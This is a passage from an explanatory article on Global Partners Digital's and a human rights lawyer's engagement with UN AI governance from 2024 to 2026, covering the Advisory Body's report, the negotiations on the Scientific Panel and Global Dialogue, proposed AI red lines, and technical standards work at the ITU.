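Other critics thought the UN should do less. Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, wrote for the Center for European Policy Analysis while the Advisory Body's final report was still in draft. She argued that UN headquarters works in secret, that the Advisory Body had ignored most of the feedback it received, and that a larger UN role could help authoritarian governments gain control over AI. She considered the UN's specialised agencies more open. The US government likewise preferred to strengthen existing agencies and called proposals for new UN mechanisms premature.

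Canales and colleagues shared some of this caution. They wanted to build on existing human rights bodies, and asked the UN to carry out and publish a human rights impact assessment before creating anything new. They disagreed with the US government over standards, which it wanted to leave to the specialist organisations that already write them. The study offers little evidence on this dispute because it did not examine any of the main technical standards organisations, such as the International Organization for Standardization. The authors acknowledge the omission, which leaves their second step less well supported than the others.

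### Limits of the study and the missing final version

The authors say they did not carry out a full human rights impact assessment. Because they had a short deadline and many institutions to cover, they relied mainly on public sources, such as civil society reports, journalism, academic papers and court cases, and on a few expert interviews. The verdicts therefore summarise what critics and supporters had already published more than they report new findings about how each institution works.

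Global Partners Digital and ECNL's *AI Global Governance* (2024) was published as a draft, with an updated version planned for later that year. No update seems to have followed. The study's page mentions no later edition, and ECNL (2025) still cited the study and its "limited number of interviews" when it answered a UN consultation in February 2025.

### The Advisory Body's final report

The Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September 2024. Its seven recommendations were for a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for training and other support, a global fund, a framework for training data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest.

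The two texts agree most closely on the first and last items in the study's order, the panel and the enforcement agency. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted the panel to report every year and to identify both areas of agreement and areas that need more research, which is close to what Canales and colleagues had asked for. It did not recommend an enforcement agency, because it found that the case for one "has not been made thus far" and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. But it left open the possibility of creating one if the risks became more serious, for example if developers came close to building systems that nobody could control.

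None of this shows that the study influenced the Advisory Body. The body received more than 250 written submissions, and it had put enforcement last in its timetable before the study appeared.

They differed on the middle steps. The Advisory Body wanted the AI office to help set up the standards exchange in its first year and, at the same time, to prepare a fund that could finance its first projects within six months of being established. Access could therefore begin before standards were in place. The Advisory Body did not recommend a prior human rights impact assessment.

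GPD responded on 30 September in *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), whose title uses the Advisory Body's initials. It repeated that risk monitoring and common standards should come before access, and criticised the Advisory Body for giving less weight to coordinating norms and for filling gaps piecemeal instead of starting from the functions. It also feared that civil society would find a central office, probably in New York, harder to influence than the UN's existing, dispersed bodies and forums. Alexander had made a similar complaint about New York, but she wanted a smaller UN role, while GPD wanted the UN to do more to align national rules with human rights. By the time GPD responded, governments had adopted the Global Digital Compact, which took up the scientific panel and the policy dialogue and left their design to the General Assembly.

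## UN negotiations, red lines and technical standards, 2024–2026

All 193 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). They then had to negotiate how its scientific panel and policy dialogue on AI would work. GPD, where Canales leads policy work, followed the talks closely. Most of its texts about them are unsigned and give the organisation's position, and only a few are her own.

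Global Partners Digital (GPD) had been involved since April 2023, when its *Global Digital Compact* (2023) responded to a UN consultation on topics from data protection to AI regulation. GPD could draw on paragraph 55 of the final UN Compact, which bases international cooperation on AI on human rights law. Lara Castro (2026) later reminded governments of this paragraph on behalf of Derechos Digitales, in *Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But the Compact did not list uses of AI that can never comply with that law, although Canales and her co-authors had proposed such a list in their 2024 study.

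Canales also worked on a UN treaty against cybercrime. Two weeks before final negotiations were due to begin, she warned in an article for the technology site CircleID that the draft posed urgent risks to privacy and freedom of expression. Global Partners Digital and groups such as Human Rights Watch had been pressing for substantial revisions since 2022. The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024.

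### Negotiating the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

The ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on the two AI bodies, according to Envoy Magazine's *Can the U.N. save us from the AI reckoning?*. Outside groups gave their views in February 2025, and a first draft and two revisions followed. Global Partners Digital liked the first revision but thought the second was a clear step backwards, and explained why in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (June 2025).

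The first revision had proposed an independent committee to help oversee the selection of experts for the Panel. The second gave governments more control, and GPD argued that a purely state-led selection would be less inclusive, transparent and balanced. The second revision also limited people from outside government to a single plenary segment of the Dialogue, whereas the first had let them take part throughout.

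GPD also objected to a new sentence limiting both bodies to non-military uses of AI. Many systems are dual-use, meaning both armies and civilian agencies can use them. Facial recognition software, for example, can help a border guard or a military targeting unit. GPD feared that the UN would ignore such systems despite their clear effects on human rights. It also complained that the draft did not connect the new bodies to existing ones that examine states' conduct, such as the UN human rights office and the Universal Periodic Review.

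The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, also could not support the draft, but for different reasons. It wanted member states to have the leading role, and institutions that would help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws. It also emphasised capacity building, meaning help with skills, institutions and infrastructure, so that the benefits of AI would spread more evenly. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities are concentrated mainly in the United States and China.

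This was awkward for GPD, which had long argued for more influence for the Global Majority. Most Global Majority governments belong to the bloc, whose position left little space for civil society. GPD did not reject capacity building, which can be compatible with a rights-based approach. For example, giving a data protection regulator enough staff builds capacity and also protects rights.

### What the final resolution changed

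The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by adopting resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, according to AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025). The Panel assesses evidence, and the Dialogue meets for two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI Now Comes the Hard Part* describes the Dialogue as the first truly global platform of its kind because it includes more than 100 countries that had largely been left out of processes such as the G7's.

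GPD got some of what it had asked for.

| GPD's request in June 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| A broader role for non-governments in choosing the experts | Largely refused. The Secretary-General proposes 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them |
| A Dialogue that involves all relevant groups | Granted in principle. The resolution calls for a multistakeholder approach |
| No outcome that states alone negotiate | Granted. The Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary |
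| No exclusion of dual-use systems | Refused. The non-military limit stayed |
| Stronger links with UN human rights bodies | Partly granted in practice. Human rights became one of the Dialogue's four themes |

The open call makes the selection of experts less closed than GPD had feared, though governments make the final decision. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for the developing countries' bloc, argues that a scientific panel needs both political legitimacy and freedom from political influence, and that an institution loses its authority when the two fall out of balance. His argument gives a reason to involve governments in the selection, since they might otherwise ignore even excellent work by the panel.

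There is also a practical case for the military exclusion, which the blog post *New places for AI Governance at the UN* (2025) calls a compromise that kept the whole arrangement from being blocked. The UN also discusses security elsewhere. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's chief executive was due to brief the Security Council on AI in September 2026. But civil society groups have far less access to the Security Council than to the Dialogue, and the compromise leaves unclear whether the exclusion covers dual-use systems.

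### GPD's call for red lines

In March 2026, after an AI summit in India, Global Partners Digital (GPD) warned of an "AI governance void". On 3 July, three days before the first Dialogue opened, it proposed a remedy in *Drawing the Line* (2026). The unsigned text calls for AI red lines, which it defines as "clear prohibitions on AI systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights". Canales had asked for prohibitions in national law when she advised Brazil's Senate in 2022, and GPD now wanted governments to coordinate them internationally.

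The definition distinguishes harms that better design or oversight can reduce, such as the errors of a badly tested diagnostic tool, from harms that are inherent to a system's purpose and that no safeguard can adequately address. GPD's main examples of systems with inherent harms are biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and systems built to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. It argues that all of them damage autonomy and reduce people to objects of control or exploitation.

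GPD asked each group at the Dialogue for something different:

- Governments should commit to red lines as part of their human rights obligations, help define them, and pay for the monitoring needed to enforce them.
- The Dialogue's co-chairs and international organisations should include red lines in official outcomes and continue the work between sessions.
- The Scientific Panel should give priority to evidence on high-risk capabilities and uses.
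- Technology companies should build the limits into their products from the start.

GPD says that none of this creates new obligations, because human rights law already requires any restriction of a right to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Its case is strongest for biometric mass surveillance, in which cameras identify everyone who passes through a public place. Such a system covers people who are not suspected of anything, and police looking for one person can usually use a narrower method. It would therefore fail the necessity test almost anywhere, and with a ban, each person affected would not have to prove this in court.

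The claim is harder to defend for the other examples. Courts apply the test case by case, while a red line rules out a whole category in advance, so GPD has to show that nothing in the category could pass the test. Predictive policing includes software that scores individuals and software that forecasts which streets will have burglaries. Street forecasts can reinforce biased policing, but it is less obvious that all of them are unlawful.

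GPD also writes that human rights law binds companies as well as states, which is an overstatement. The treaties bind states, and the UN Guiding Principles, which cover companies, are not a treaty. So a government that wanted to stop a company from selling a manipulative chatbot would often have to pass a new law.

### Red lines at the first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, while EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance above 4,200.

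Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities, along with safety, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings. An official from the UN human rights office ran the session on human rights, according to a UN transcript. At that session, the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) asked governments to adopt prohibitions or moratoriums, and pointed out that a 2024 General Assembly resolution already reflected the principle. The resolution calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, but it is not binding and does not specify which systems those are.

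Five civil society coalitions tried to fill this gap after the meeting. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they asked the co-chairs to name cases in their summary where agreement on a ban or moratorium was clear or emerging:

- biometric mass surveillance;
- social scoring that leads to adverse treatment;
- manipulative or deceptive design;
- AI that enables lethal force;
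- targeting decisions without meaningful human control;
- AI that meaningfully increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

The coalitions' list is illustrative, but it omits predictive policing, on which GPD had said there was broad agreement. The items on lethal force and targeting conflict with the military exclusion that GPD had opposed a year earlier. Weapons of mass destruction were also absent from GPD's examples, which all concerned surveillance, judgement or manipulation of people.

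The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging convergence reported by the co-chairs: AI's promise for development, the need to close divides in computing power and skills, respect for human rights (with particular attention to children), and the need for international cooperation. Red lines were not among them. Human rights fared better than GPD had reason to expect in June 2025, but the co-chairs presented them as a consideration throughout a system's life, without an attached prohibition.

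GPD's own preferences made a stronger result less likely. In 2025 it had urged the UN to avoid outcomes that only states negotiate, because governments could then shut everyone else out. A summary by two co-chairs avoids that problem but commits no government to anything. GPD also promised a policy brief after the Dialogue on how to define, implement and enforce red lines under existing law. As of 24 November 2026, no such brief appeared on its blog or news list.

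### Objections on definition and enforcement

On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue, two of the civil society coalitions and the UN human rights office held a session on putting red lines into practice. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) records that participants, most of them sympathetic to the idea, still saw a need for a shared understanding of what a red line is.

They also said that scale matters because cumulative effects can make a use objectionable, which complicates GPD's definition. A camera that recognises staff at a laboratory door may be acceptable even if the same software would be objectionable on every street corner. The harm then comes from how widely an agency uses the system, which a definition based on the system's purpose would miss.

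Chile's Alerta Niñez is a hard case for a ban on social scoring, because the ministry used its risk scores to offer help that families could refuse. The coalitions' wording requires adverse treatment, so it might allow such a system. GPD's shorter phrase leaves unclear whether the system would be banned.

Enforcement is the larger difficulty. Participants described accountability for AI harms as fragmented, local and ineffective, and blamed gaps in regulation, weak institutions and the power of a few companies. They wanted to close loopholes in existing bans, such as those in the EU's AI Act. They also urged policymakers to act on the harms that human rights groups have already documented instead of waiting for scientific consensus. GPD's request for more evidence from the Panel is compatible with that position, as long as governments do not treat the Panel's work as a reason to delay.

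Governments may not want to enforce red lines on human rights grounds. The legal scholars Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns found no reference to human rights in the statements submitted by the G77 and China, Japan or Türkiye, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their positions on human rights law. The scholars conclude in EJIL: Talk! that the human rights approach divides states, and that universal access to AI is the theme most likely to produce commitments.

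A missing phrase in a two-day meeting's statement is weak evidence of opposition, particularly as Japan has ratified the main human rights treaties, but it does show what delegations chose to emphasise. The scholars add that governance would need to set the conditions of access, which gives GPD an opportunity. Canales and her co-authors had already argued that countries should receive AI on terms that protect human rights. Under such terms, a government that wants computing power could agree to ban mass surveillance in return. Wealthy states and companies would have to offer enough to make the deal attractive.

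### Who chooses the direction

Canales returned to the UN process on 2 October 2026 in a post under her own name, *Finding a North Star for UN AI Governance*. She writes that humanity "is already shaken by AI" and argues that AI's effect on human rights should be a matter of choice, not chance, and that the key question is who gets to choose.

Konstantinos Komaitis had used the same image in July, in Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Had a North Star*. He argued that democracies and autocracies disagreed bitterly about the internet but shared one goal, that networks should be able to connect with one another, and that standards and institutions developed around it. AI has no such shared goal, he argued, so governments build institutions without agreeing on what they are for.

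Canales's question comes before Komaitis's because the shared aim will depend on who helps choose it. She took the same approach when she compared national AI strategies in 2020, asking who had taken part before considering what the strategies contained.

By that measure, the first Dialogue did only moderately well. The five coalitions praised the co-chairs' openness but reported that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented and that governments and other groups had few chances to talk directly. They asked for help with visas, clear confirmation for speakers, at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and a way for people to contribute if they could not attend. Some civil society groups had described the consultations as "more monologue than dialogue", according to a Global Network Initiative report. New co-chairs are preparing the second Dialogue, which will meet in New York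 in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that they use the Panel's findings to structure it.

### Why a human rights lawyer works on standards

Engineers make many choices that affect rights when they write technical standards, the specifications that let products from different makers work together. These choices never come before a diplomatic conference. A standard may determine which identifiers a device broadcasts, what a network records or how long a system keeps data. In the contact-tracing apps that Canales studied in 2020, how much data officials held depended on whether the design was centralised or decentralised, regardless of privacy law.

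Companies then build to the standard and governments buy the products. By the time a court asks whether a system is necessary and proportionate, replacing it may be very expensive. ECNL's *How to engage with internet standardisation and governance bodies?* argues more generally that these bodies increasingly shape how people can use the internet. This work also fills a gap in the 2024 study of institutions by Canales and her co-authors, which left out the main standards organisations.

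The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, has 194 member states and more than 1,000 members from outside government, according to *International Telecommunication Union* by Global Partners Digital (GPD). GPD rates the agency as only partly open to civil society. GPD's 2024 guide for newcomers, *Navigating Human Rights in the Digital Environment*, explained what was at stake at that year's World Telecommunication Standardisation Assembly, how groups could take part and what they should press for. GPD's staff wrote the guide collectively, and it does not credit any part to Canales individually.

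Global Partners Digital's staff page lists the June 2026 report *Human Rights Impact Assessment for Digital Public Infrastructure* among her works. Digital public infrastructure refers to shared systems, such as digital identity, payments and data exchange, that many services depend on. The report gives governments and others a method for studying how people and communities interact with these systems, and for finding and addressing the effects on human rights and the rule of law.

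Early assessment matters especially for infrastructure because one fault can affect every service built on it. If a state requires a digital identity for health care, pensions and school enrolment, a person who cannot register loses access to all three. Her pandemic essay had raised the related problem of people missing from the data. The five coalitions raised it again in 2026, writing that the 2.2 billion people still offline are largely absent from the data behind AI.

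In October 2026 GPD and its partners released a test version of Tech Harms Check, which lets a user's AI assistant look for possible human rights problems in a digital project. It should make a first check cheaper for small organisations, which is useful because few of the Latin American systems in the 2021 facial recognition report had undergone any study. But GPD had warned in July about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output as objective. A reassuring answer could lead a project team to skip the harder work of talking to the people affected.

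In her most recent work on standards, Canales joined the UK delegation to the ITU's 2026 plenipotentiary conference, scheduled for 9 to 27 November in Doha, in a supporting role. The conference meets every four years and decides the agency's leadership, finances and strategy, and thus how far its influence extends. The Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2026) urged governments to preserve the existing model of internet governance, in which engineers, companies and civil society share decisions with states. In September, Canales and a member of the US delegation published a guide to the conference for civil society groups.

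A lawyer on a government delegation has access to drafts and to the officials who negotiate them, which an observer may not get. But a delegation presents its government's position, so its members are less free to criticise that position in public. GPD had joined other groups in July 2026 to urge the same UK government not to restrict virtual private networks in the name of child safety.
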